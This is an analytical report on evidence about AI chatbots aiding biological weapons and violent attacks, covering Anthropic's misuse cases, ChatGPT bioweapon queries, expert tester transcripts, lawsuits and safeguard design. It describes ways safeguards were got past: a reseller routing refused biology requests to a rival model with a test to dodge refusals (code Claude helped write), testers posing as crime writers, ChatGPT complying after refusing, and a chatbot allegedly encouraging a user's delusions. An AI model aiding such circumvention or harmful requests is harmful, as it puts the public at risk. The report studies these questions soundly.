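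| Work | Who used Claude | What the safeguards blocked | What happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Virologists served by a reseller platform, for a project at a military research institute | All the exchanges tied to the grant request | The platform sent refused requests to a competitor's model, and the research went on |
| Bird flu | One researcher outside the US with a credible institutional affiliation | High-risk work on the stronger models | Weeks of help from two of the weakest models |
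| Orthopoxviruses, the family of smallpox and mpox | One customer of a reseller, for a state-associated laboratory | Nothing | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported program | Very little, by design | Claude helped build a collection of venom molecules and software to optimize them |
| Toxins | A researcher in a national research program | Very little, by design | Claude helped redesign toxins on a computer and write progress reports |

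In the chikungunya case, a software developer got past the safeguards, and other people did the virology. The developer ran the platform for dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, and saw them as customers annoyed by Claude's blocks. The developer therefore built the mechanism that passed refused requests to another company's model, so the virologists did not need any skill at jailbreaking. The selection argument does not account for this possibility. Even if few people have both laboratory skill and bypass skill, a scientist can pay someone else to provide the missing one.

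After Anthropic's bans in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform using ordinary consumer subscriptions. The scientists kept reaching Claude through other companies. The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start, and wrote a test that failed if a request that Claude would reject reached it. Claude wrote much of that code. It also helped edit the research papers, which led Anthropic to conclude that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

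Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say which model received the refused requests or whether it answered them, so outsiders can't tell how much help the scientists lost. The platform's developer kept working around the refusals, which is weak evidence that they were a real nuisance.

The bird-flu researcher, by contrast, was skilled enough to plan serious virology, probably had access to virus samples, and went to some trouble to reach Claude from an unsupported region. But the conversations, which lasted several weeks, all took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the stronger models' classifiers blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mostly clerical help, with some data analysis and study design.

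Of the recorded cases, this one comes closest to a counterexample to the selection argument, because a trained scientist did not get past the classifiers and settled for weaker help. But Anthropic does not say that the researcher tried hard to reach the stronger models and failed. The researcher may have been content with help on routine work, or may have taken the harder questions to another company's chatbot, where Anthropic could not see them. Anthropic is also judging its own safeguards.

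The orthopoxvirus application got past the classifier because it proposed to weaken a virus by removing one of its defenses against the immune system. Knowing how to do this helps vaccine developers, but it could also help someone who wanted to preserve the defense. Opus 5 gave one customer the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan in an hour. The reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, so an investigator reviewing the whole account would have seen different people's work mixed together.

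The venom and toxin projects passed for a different reason. Anthropic designed the classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Toxins do not spread from person to person, and both researchers were working on new molecules, mostly with therapeutic aims such as painkillers. A filter strict enough to stop these projects would also stop a good deal of drug discovery. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions. Although it relies heavily on classifiers, the company concluded that they cannot reliably detect intent in such technical work, and that it can safely offer the most advanced biology help only to vetted users.

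The toxin researcher also told Claude to keep the identity of the bacterial and viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports. This is one of the more suspicious details in the five cases, though researchers can have ordinary reasons for confidentiality.

### Weapons programs or ordinary science?

Nobody has shown that any of the five projects belonged to a weapons program. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the published information is not enough to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to one. He would want to see each researcher's publications and funding, the institution's affiliations, and other evidence that the country has an active program. Outsiders cannot check these things because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, partly to avoid exposing the scientists to harm.

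Koblentz also noted that the pathogens in the report circulate naturally and threaten public health, and that the US military sponsors research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. He said the efforts to get around access controls could come from a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons program, or just from scientists trying to use the best tools available. An anonymous specialist in AI and biosecurity also suggested an innocent explanation to Gounder, that researchers in blocked countries wanted the help their American and European colleagues already had.

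Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek report on an article in *Science*, cites Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, who considers many and perhaps all of the experiments basic biology. Researchers often study mutations that have already appeared in nature to learn how a virus causes disease. Andersen says Claude can refuse even to compare the genomes of two Ebola strains. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who has advised Anthropic but did not work on the report, wants companies to keep publishing real cases but warns that people may be overestimating how useful current models are for misuse. David Gillum of Arizona State University asks how much power private companies should have to decide which research AI may support.

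Two former US officials who reviewed the report before its release were much more alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world support for the fear that bad actors use AI covertly. Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though he found it concerning that a military institution was doing the research.

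The evidence supports Koblentz's caution better than Weber's conclusion. Military funding, secrecy and dangerous viruses are consistent with a weapons program but also common in legitimate research. Anthropic also found them by looking for users who seemed suspicious. When the company separately examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

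### Trained scientists and novices

The five cases offer some evidence about trained scientists. The chikungunya and bird-flu users had institutions, colleagues and probably laboratories, and would have continued their research without Claude. The selection argument does not apply to people like them, because they were not going to fail. Refusals sent some of them to another company's model and left one with weaker help. Bans interrupted the chikungunya platform for days. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat from Claude's help.

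Anthropic's cases provide almost no evidence about novices, even though the company built the classifier mainly with novices in mind. It chose its most notable and novel cases, and some came from investigating accounts that hid their location, a method that would not pick out a beginner with an ordinary subscription. A novice who gave up after a refusal would leave only a blocked message, with no operation to investigate. If the selection argument is right, such people were harmless. Defenders suspect that some were not, but the blocked messages would look the same in either case.

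Anthropic makes one observation that favors the critics. It regards openly stated malicious intent as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, because capable people know that developers are watching and make their requests look harmless. The requests that are easiest to block would then come mostly from the people least able to use the answers. Anthropic could partly investigate how many of those people would have succeeded with a good assistant's help. It could publish how many users with no apparent biology training trigger the classifier, how many of them try again, how far they get, and how many stop asking. For now, evidence about less expert users comes mostly from other sources, including lawsuits and other companies' chat records.

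## What attackers have asked chatbots, and the "publicly available information" defense

The largest known set of suspicious biology requests from the general public was sent to ChatGPT. On July 25, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked it how to make poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer, and that it had answered some of them in detail. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, says the newspaper relied on current and former employees of the major AI companies, including OpenAI, and on policy advisers and weapons researchers. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons. Most were therefore not about the pandemic weapons that worry developers most.

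Experts in biology and terrorism later read the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". The instructions were reportedly simple enough for a high school student to follow. Neither judgment measures uplift, because an accurate, easy-to-follow answer can also be on the first page of search results. Nobody has published a comparison with what the same people would have found without ChatGPT.

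OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the authorities. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that no US federal law required OpenAI to do so. The company says it refers users to the police when it sees a credible, real-world danger. It presumably saw none here, but nobody outside the company can check. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. It is unclear whether a single user's question would count as an incident.

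The biggest unknown is what the users intended. Pearl reads the *Journal*'s report as strongly implying that they were real users and not testers working for the company. But real users include novelists, students and people who want to see what a chatbot will say, as well as people who want to hurt someone. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology cannot reliably tell a crime writer or a biosecurity scientist from someone planning a real crime (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*). He thinks a credible threat shows up only in a person's behavior over several sessions. OpenAI has the chat histories to review that behavior, but it has not said how many of the hundreds of users came back, gave a reason or mentioned a victim.

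ChatGPT gave these answers partly because of how OpenAI chose to balance refusals against usefulness. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that executives told staff the models should not say "no" too often, because health researchers would suffer. The safeguards failed to withhold some answers, but somebody still noticed the people asking.

### Transcripts from expert testers

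Three months earlier, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) had described more than a dozen chatbot conversations. They came from scientists, some of whom AI companies had hired to test their products, so they show what an expert can get out of a chatbot, not what attackers have asked. Kevin Esvelt, who ran the 2023 exercise with Llama 2, supplied many of them. He often posed as a scientist interested in viruses, and sometimes as a crime writer or an ethicist. The newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, left out the most dangerous details.

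A scientist in the Midwest asked a Google research tool for a protocol to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words. He thought the answer contained mistakes but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. In another conversation, ChatGPT declined to help model how biological material would spread through the air, but then did so. Claude refused to discuss a crop disease and suggested continuing with an older model, which discussed it in detail. Anthropic said the switch was deliberate because older models are less likely to give harmful information.

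The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked at one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists plan, because experienced actors often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could build a virus at all, but he too worried about experienced actors. The experts had no control group for comparison, so their opinions have the same weakness as the verdicts of the *Journal*'s reviewers.

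The companies' replies rested on different claims, though short summaries of the article make them sound alike. Google said its biology team had found that Esvelt's conversations with Gemini contained publicly available information and were not harmful. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic argued that "plausible-sounding text" is very different from what someone would need to act. OpenAI said that its example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. Only Google's reply depends on the information being public; Anthropic's, for example, would hold even if the information were secret. OpenAI used the public-information argument for a different case in the article, the arrest of a doctor in India.

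### Toxin cases in court

Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested the doctor on suspicion of preparing an attack with ricin, a plant toxin, for the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google searches that use AI. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. Google said it did not know enough to comment.

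The public court record does not establish what a chatbot contributed. The newspaper dates the arrest to August, but Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* gives November 2025. It reports that India's National Investigation Agency has charged the doctor and two other men. The agency's statement describes foreign handlers, illegal weapons and a laboratory in the doctor's home, but does not mention a chatbot. IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* notes that no court has yet tested the charges. A special court refused the doctor bail in August 2026, according to a Gujarati newspaper report, *અમદાવાદ* (Chavda, 2026). The judge reasoned that a medical professional must have known how serious ricin is. A doctor also probably needed a chatbot's help less than most people would, which would reduce any uplift.

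A second case is even less certain because it rests on one side's claims in a civil lawsuit. Akila News' *પતિને ઝેર આપવાના કાવતરામાં ChatGPT નો ઉપયોગ!* (2026), another report in Gujarati, says a North Carolina man has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. He alleges that his wife used ChatGPT to plan to poison him during a marital dispute and that the chatbot encouraged her delusions. He fell seriously ill in September 2025 and says he later found a note in her handwriting.

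As of late November 2026, no court appears to have found that a chatbot helped someone make or use a toxin or a pathogen. This is weak evidence either way about the danger, because biological attacks have always been rare, capable chatbots are only a few years old, and trials take a long time. Critics can still cite it as a sign that the danger is theoretical.

### Shootings, an explosion and an insurgency

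The public-information defense has a longer record in cases of ordinary violence. These cases are weak evidence about biology, where the work is much harder, but they show what companies mean by the defense and which questions it doesn't answer.

| Case | Confirmed or admitted | Alleged or unresolved | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas vehicle explosion, January 2025 | Police found that the soldier who died had asked ChatGPT about explosives | Whether the answers made any difference | The information was public, and ChatGPT had warned against harmful acts |
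| Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | Two people died, and a man awaits trial | That ChatGPT helped him plan and encouraged his delusions | The answers were factual and widely available, and ChatGPT encouraged nothing illegal |
| Tumbler Ridge shootings in Canada, February 2026 | The attacker killed eight people; OpenAI had banned the account months earlier | That a report to the police would have prevented the attack | An apology for not alerting the police; the lawsuits belong in a Canadian court |

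The accused man in Florida has pleaded not guilty, and his trial will not start until June 2027, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. So far, most of what is known about his use of ChatGPT comes from the civil suits. The widow of one victim alleges that he sent the chatbot thousands of messages and got help with weapons and timing. Florida's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*. Gold (2026), in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*, quotes OpenAI's response that ChatGPT gave factual answers with "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet". In the same statement, OpenAI promised to keep working on safeguards to detect harmful intent.

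In September 2026, OpenAI also argued in court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not legally a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow responded that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court on November 25 to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). No ruling on the defense had become public by then.

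The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are mostly about OpenAI's failure to alert the police. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* that OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's descriptions of violence months before the shootings. Staff debated calling the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, and the attacker opened a second account. By September 2026, OpenAI faced 37 lawsuits from affected families and one from the province of British Columbia. Some reports say that ChatGPT also gave tactical advice, but the failure to report would be the same even if all of that advice were available in a public library. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI argued in its September motions that Canadian courts are better placed to judge the case, which concerns where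 to hold the trial rather than who is responsible.

The evidence about organized groups comes from researchers rather than courts. In July 2026 the University of Cambridge published a study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist insurgency. The Irish Times reports that the group's fighters used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for combat operations and weapons engineering as well as propaganda. A group with five chatbots to choose from illustrates displacement well, since one company's refusal hinders it very little.

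Pearl retells a New York Times story in which fighters reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practiced a lot, and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl says a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped as much. That may be right, but the fighters evidently found a chatbot more convenient, and convenience can decide whether a busy commander pursues an idea.

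### What "publicly available" proves

The defense is often sound as a claim about causation. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, a writer for *Reason* magazine, makes the best case for it in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*. She points out that the gunman allegedly learned from ChatGPT when a campus building was busy and how common guns work, which he could have found with a basic search. If he would have carried out the attack in the same way without ChatGPT, its answers did not cause the deaths, even if they were objectionable in other ways.

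Companies and their defenders sometimes go further and imply that a public answer adds nothing. That does not follow, because a person still has to find public information, recognize it and put it together with everything else. Suppose that a project needs $n$ separate facts, all of them public, and that someone working alone would find each one in usable form with probability $f$. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all of them is

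$$f^{\,n}.$$

With three easy facts and $f = 0.99$, the person succeeds 97 percent of the time, so a chatbot that supplied every fact correctly would add 3 percentage points. With twenty harder facts and $f = 0.9$, the person succeeds 12 percent of the time, and the same chatbot would add 88 points. These figures are invented, and real chatbots make mistakes. Every fact is public in both examples. The defense therefore works much better for a shooting than for a long biological project, and a company can't extend it from one to the other without checking how many facts the project needs and how hard they are to find. Zhang and colleagues' novices got uplift from information that was mostly public.

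The defense also assumes that the person knows what to look for. David Relman told The New York Times that the chatbot he tested was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A search engine can return a page only if somebody types a relevant query, but a chatbot can suggest the query or offer the information without one. For an expert like Relman, the chatbot's choice of what to bring up may have been most of what it added.

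Chatbots also tailor answers to the user's situation. This matters little to someone asking how a common gun works, but more to someone with unusual equipment and a failed experiment. However, the laboratory trial suggests that the tailored advice may be wrong.

Encouragement would affect $N$, the number of attempts a year, which the uplift experiments do not measure because the researchers tell volunteers what to attempt. A chatbot that keeps a lonely, angry person talking about an attack could raise $N$ without teaching them anything new. The widow in the Florida case alleges something like this, which OpenAI denies. Conversation can also lower $N$. Brown notes that, according to the same complaint, ChatGPT advised the man to see a therapist and twice directed him to a suicide prevention hotline. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the public-information defense addresses neither.

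A company may still be responsible for what its chatbot told an attacker, even if the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. Most people would blame a shopkeeper who sold a common tool to a customer who had just announced a murder, even if the next shop would have sold it too, because the shopkeeper knew what the customer planned. In the Florida case, OpenAI says it could not have known, and Brown supports this by noting that the questions about guns, crowds and past shootings may have come in separate sessions. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the company's staff had seen enough to debate whether to call the police.

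Lawyers disagree about whether such knowledge creates a duty. Bryan Choi of the University of Colorado Boulder told Kitson that a chatbot does not have the "special relationship" with its user that a therapist has with a patient, which makes it hard to hold a company liable for not warning anyone. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University adds that AI companies lack therapists' training and professional standards for judging threats. She also worries that monitoring would flag minority groups more often. Brown expects police to be overwhelmed by useless reports if companies report everyone who asks about guns or mental health. That objection is reasonable for shootings but much weaker for biology, because the *Journal* reported only a few hundred users worldwide in about a year, few enough for trained staff to review one by one.

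### Blocking answers that supposedly add nothing

The developers' two public positions are hard to reconcile. When a journalist or a plaintiff produces a dangerous answer, the company says that the information was already available. When the company describes its safeguards, it says that blocking such answers protects the public. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it can disrupt attempts to obtain "harmful biological information", three months after dismissing the Indian doctor's questions as a search for things already online. Blocking such answers helps only if they give attackers some uplift beyond what is already available; otherwise, the blocks are theater for those questions.

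The two positions may be about different answers. Anthropic's 2025 protections, for example, targeted extended help rather than single, commonly available facts. A company that draws this line can call one leaked answer harmless and still want to stop the hundredth in a series. This is a good reply when the company has drawn the line in advance, but it does not fit every case. In the *Times* article, all three companies said the conversations lacked the detail needed to cause harm, and Google added that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol. Google may have a good reason for the change, but that reason cannot be that the old answer was harmless.

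Uncertainty is a better explanation. A developer might believe that an answer is 95 percent likely to be useless to an attacker and still refuse to give it, because the other 5 percent includes a very bad outcome and nobody can tell from one question where a conversation is going. Refusing can be reasonable even if the answer would have turned out to be harmless. But a company that reasons this way should say afterwards that the answer *probably* added little, because "it was public" sounds more certain than the company's own policy.

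The attackers in the lawsuits are also a selected group. A man who carries out an attack has already shown that he is determined, so he might well have found the information elsewhere if a chatbot had refused. A company can therefore be right both that a refusal would not have stopped this attacker and that refusals stop other dangerous people, who never appear in a complaint.

Blocked requests can also help a company find dangerous users, even when the information they want is publicly available, but this only helps if somebody acts on what the company finds. In Tumbler Ridge, the company detected the user months in advance, and the only consequence was a ban.

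A simpler, more cynical explanation for the inconsistency is that lawyers write the statements about liability and safety teams write the ones about safeguards. That could easily be true, but it wouldn't show which statement is wrong.

Companies could test the defense on their own records. They could give the questions attackers asked to people with similar backgrounds, allow them only a search engine and the same amount of time, and have outside experts grade both sets of answers without knowing which came from the chatbot. If the search engine group's answers were as good, the company would have evidence for its defense and a reason to stop refusing those questions to everyone else. If the chatbot's answers were clearly better, the company would have to give up the defense for those questions but would have a much stronger case for its safeguards.

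## Are today's safeguards preparation for more capable models?

Another reason for developers to block answers that add little today is that the next model's answers may add a lot. On this view, refusals on a weak model are worthwhile even if the skeptics are right about that model, because the company learns to build protections it will need later. No measurement of a current model can refute this argument, which is a reason to be wary of it. It has to be judged by what companies learned from their early safeguards and how well they recognized when they needed stronger ones.

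### Why developers start early

It takes time to build a classifier and test it against people trying to bypass it. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its classifiers since 2025 to make them harder to bypass and cheaper to run, and it generally holds a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a major change. A company that starts this work only after discovering that a model has a dangerous ability must either leave the model unguarded in the meantime or keep it off the market.

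Suppose that a dangerous ability appears in a released model, that the developer notices it $d$ months later, and that a safeguard takes $T$ months to build. A developer that waits until it notices leaves the ability unguarded for $d+T$ months. A developer that began work $s$ months before the ability appeared, and switches the safeguard on without waiting for proof, leaves it unguarded for only

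$$\max(0,\;T-s)$$

months. If $d$ is 2 and $T$ is 6 (invented figures), waiting leaves a gap of eight months and starting six months early leaves none.

A developer can take a long time to learn how dangerous a model is. In February 2026, nine months after releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk that model and its successors posed. The company can test them only on stand-in tasks, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and nobody knows how skilled an attacker would be.

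Mistakes also do less harm while models are less capable. A hole in a filter does little damage if the model could not have helped an attacker much, and the company can find and fix the hole before a stronger model arrives.

The earlier test for whether safeguards are worth keeping compared their yearly benefit with their yearly cost to legitimate users, $C$. For a model whose danger is uncertain, let $B$ be the benefit if the model can give attackers serious help, $q$ the chance that it can, and $V$ the value of the practice for later models. Early safeguards are then worth having if

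$$qB+V>C.$$

In the earlier invented example, $B$ was 100 million dollars a year. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 5 percent, $qB$ is 5 million dollars a year. If refusals cost researchers 20 million dollars a year, the value of the practice, $V$, would have to be at least 15 million a year to justify the refusals. A critic can accept this reasoning and still argue that $V$ is close to zero, because each new model needs a new filter.

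### Beginners and experts

When Anthropic turned on stronger protections with Opus 4 in May 2025, it called the decision precautionary. It could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic background in science or engineering develop weapons.

The result of Anthropic's planning trial was close to the company's threshold, which was 2.8 times the score of the group that had only the internet. That group scored 25 percent, so the threshold was 70 percent. People using Opus 4 scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points, so the margin of error extended above the threshold. All of them made critical errors. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model of the same generation, scored 42 percent, and Anthropic left that model on its baseline protections.

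OpenAI took a similar precaution that summer. According to The Decoder's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, the company internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards.

Both decisions concerned people with little training. In September 2026, however, Anthropic wrote that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models to be "well below" the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. This doesn't show that the 2025 alarm was false, because a model might coach a beginner through a known procedure and still have nothing to offer a virologist. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence that the precaution was unnecessary, because it found no clear gain for novices using chatbots of that period. But its results came out only in 2026, long after the companies had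 to decide.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds, which MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* describes in an outside assessment of the company's reasoning about a later model. The lower one, CB-1, covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making known chemical or biological weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and the company asks whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up.

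| Model and date of release | People with basic training, known weapons | Experts or well-resourced groups, new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Serious help not ruled out | Well below the level of helping (judged in 2026) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Strong protections as standard | No uplift yet, but substantial uncertainty |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Treated as capable | Below the threshold, but able to give significant uplift without safeguards |
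| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Treated as capable | Below the threshold |

In June, Anthropic said that the model had not reached the higher threshold, but that an unguarded version could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The two statements are compatible if the threshold requires more than significant help. Anthropic's February risk report had described the scenario behind the threshold as new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. The company called the June judgment "much less clear" than earlier ones. In August, it said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, but it went on to discuss sophisticated actors and state weapons programs, so that claim cannot confirm the 2025 fears about beginners.

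The best support for the preparation argument comes from the months before Fable 5. In February 2026, the only protection against new weapons that Anthropic listed was continued monitoring of its models' abilities. It named the classifiers it had built to stop beginners as a possible addition. Four months later, it had a model it thought could help experts, and it used classifiers to block nearly all biology. If Anthropic had dismissed the 2025 precaution as theater, it would probably have had no tested classifiers to adapt and would have had to hold the model back.

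### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter blocks and Mythos went only to vetted partners. Anthropic promoted Fable as a tool for drug discovery at the June 2026 launch, and AI researchers protested when they learned that it would send many biology and chemistry questions to an older model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad.

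The filter's breadth probably made it harder to beat with disguised requests. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes Anthropic's claim that outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of its bug bounty. Other testing firms also failed to find one. These results cover the model's safeguards in general, including those against hacking.

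Anthropic spent several weeks on the August retuning, which cut biology blocks by about 85 percent. It consulted experts inside and outside the company and checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. People could again ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework, and doctors got more help with clinical work. But the company conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

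In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Fable 5.1 blocked about as often as the August version, only about 9 blocks remained for every 100 at launch ($0.15 \times 0.6 = 0.09$). Either most of the original blocks fell on harmless questions or the newer filters miss some dangerous ones. Anthropic says the first explanation is right and that 5.2's safeguards are as robust as 5.1's. The best outside evidence on Fable's jailbreak resistance, FAR.AI's test, almost certainly predates the August change, so it can't confirm this.

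This case gives mixed evidence on $V$, the value of practice. After a year of running narrower classifiers, Anthropic still had no precise filter ready for expert biology, which suggests that the practice carried over poorly. The older filters had to recognize help with known weapons, while the new one has to separate dangerous research from ordinary research, and the difference often lies in what the researcher intends. On the other hand, the practice seems to have made the company faster. It already had testers and experience in writing classifier rules, and it took only about two months to go from blocking almost everything to allowing most everyday questions.

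### Verified access for life scientists

Since a classifier can't reliably detect a researcher's intent, Anthropic also verifies who is asking, and arranging that for its strongest models took months.

In *Expanding support for scientists* (August 2026), Anthropic told biology and chemistry researchers that they would be limited to its Opus models for the time being. It was setting up a program with the US government to give life scientists access to the stronger Mythos models, and had just enrolled the first participants. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the program now existed and that enrollment would open soon. By November, organizations could apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Most professional biologists had therefore gone several months without a way to apply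 for the Mythos models' full abilities. A company could spare them this wait by starting to design such a program before it needed one.

Verification has to continue after the initial identity check. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos users must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. The chikungunya case shows why Anthropic wants this, because that platform used a service that stored no data, which hid what its users were asking. The model is also poor at judging credentials. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

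### False alarms and self-grading

Early safeguards can use up the credibility that a company will need when the danger is real. The anonymous biologist writing on cremieux.xyz accuses Anthropic of making strong public claims about biological risk with poor public evidence, and warns that such claims invite governments to restrict useful biology. When the essay appeared in June 2026, Fable 5 was offline because the US government had ordered that foreign nationals lose access. That dispute seems to have been about the model's hacking abilities, but the biologist expected biology to be next.

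The 2025 precaution holds up fairly well against this criticism. Anthropic had said that it could not rule out a danger, and that statement remains true even if the danger never appears. Anthropic also described biological misuse of AI as a low-probability scenario and admitted that its own staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

This defense does not work for the August 2026 statement, because it makes the positive claim that Fable 5 could give attackers abilities they could not find anywhere else. If a good trial found no such uplift, Anthropic would have been wrong, even though it was being cautious. The claim is also more useful than the 2025 one because outsiders with access to an unguarded version could test it.

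So far, Anthropic has mostly tested such claims itself. MCNAIR wants it to develop new tests of expert-level ability with third parties, run more trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May 2026, before Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not run the planning trial on its strongest models either. It reserves that expensive trial for weaker models that might not need strong protections, and applies those protections to any model at least as capable as Opus 4. This is sensibly cautious, but it leaves the company without a comparable figure for how much its best models help beginners.

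Anthropic chooses the thresholds and makes the final judgment, although outsiders take part in the evaluations. Deloitte graded the plans in the trial, SecureBio helped develop some of the tests, and US and British government institutes test models before release. Anthropic applied strong protections to Opus 4 even though the trial score was below the threshold. Only its own policy would stop it from using the same discretion to release a model with weaker protections.

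### Commercial pressure

GPT-5 is the usual example of a company weakening a precaution. The Decoder reports that OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating in the fall of 2025, a few months after flagging it as high-risk, even though employees kept finding problematic answers after its release. If a company can drop a precaution when it becomes inconvenient, having practiced it may not protect anyone when a more dangerous model arrives.

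A lower rating can also be the right response to better evidence, and a precaution that nobody could reverse would be hard to defend. But The Decoder gives no reason for the downgrade and does not say whether it led OpenAI to loosen any filter. The laboratory trial could not have prompted the downgrade, since its results came later. Without the evidence behind the change, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI was correcting its rating or giving in to commercial pressure. A public explanation for every lowered rating would help, as would an outside check on the tests behind it.

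Anthropic faces similar pressure. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company plans its own drug programs, has opened a laboratory for physical experiments and is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion. Its safeguards turn away biologists who would otherwise be customers. Anthropic nevertheless kept professional biology blocked on Fable through the August and November releases, which is some evidence that it had not given in to the pressure. A catastrophe traced to Claude would also badly damage the company's value, so it has a commercial reason to keep safeguards as well as to loosen them.

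### Weaker models and free ones

Older models can remain available after a company puts strong safeguards on a new one. In February 2026, Anthropic still offered several models with only baseline protections, including Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two that the bird-flu researcher used. Anthropic argues that these models add little catastrophic risk even if attackers have full access to them. That is debatable, given Sonnet 4's result in the planning trial. Companies do eventually retire older closed models. The bird-flu researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic began retiring Sonnet 4.

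Opus 5, the fallback that answers the biology questions Fable blocks, raises a similar problem because Anthropic treats it as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Fable's additional blocks therefore mainly keep attackers from getting expert-level help, and stopping attackers with basic training depends on Opus 5's own safeguards.

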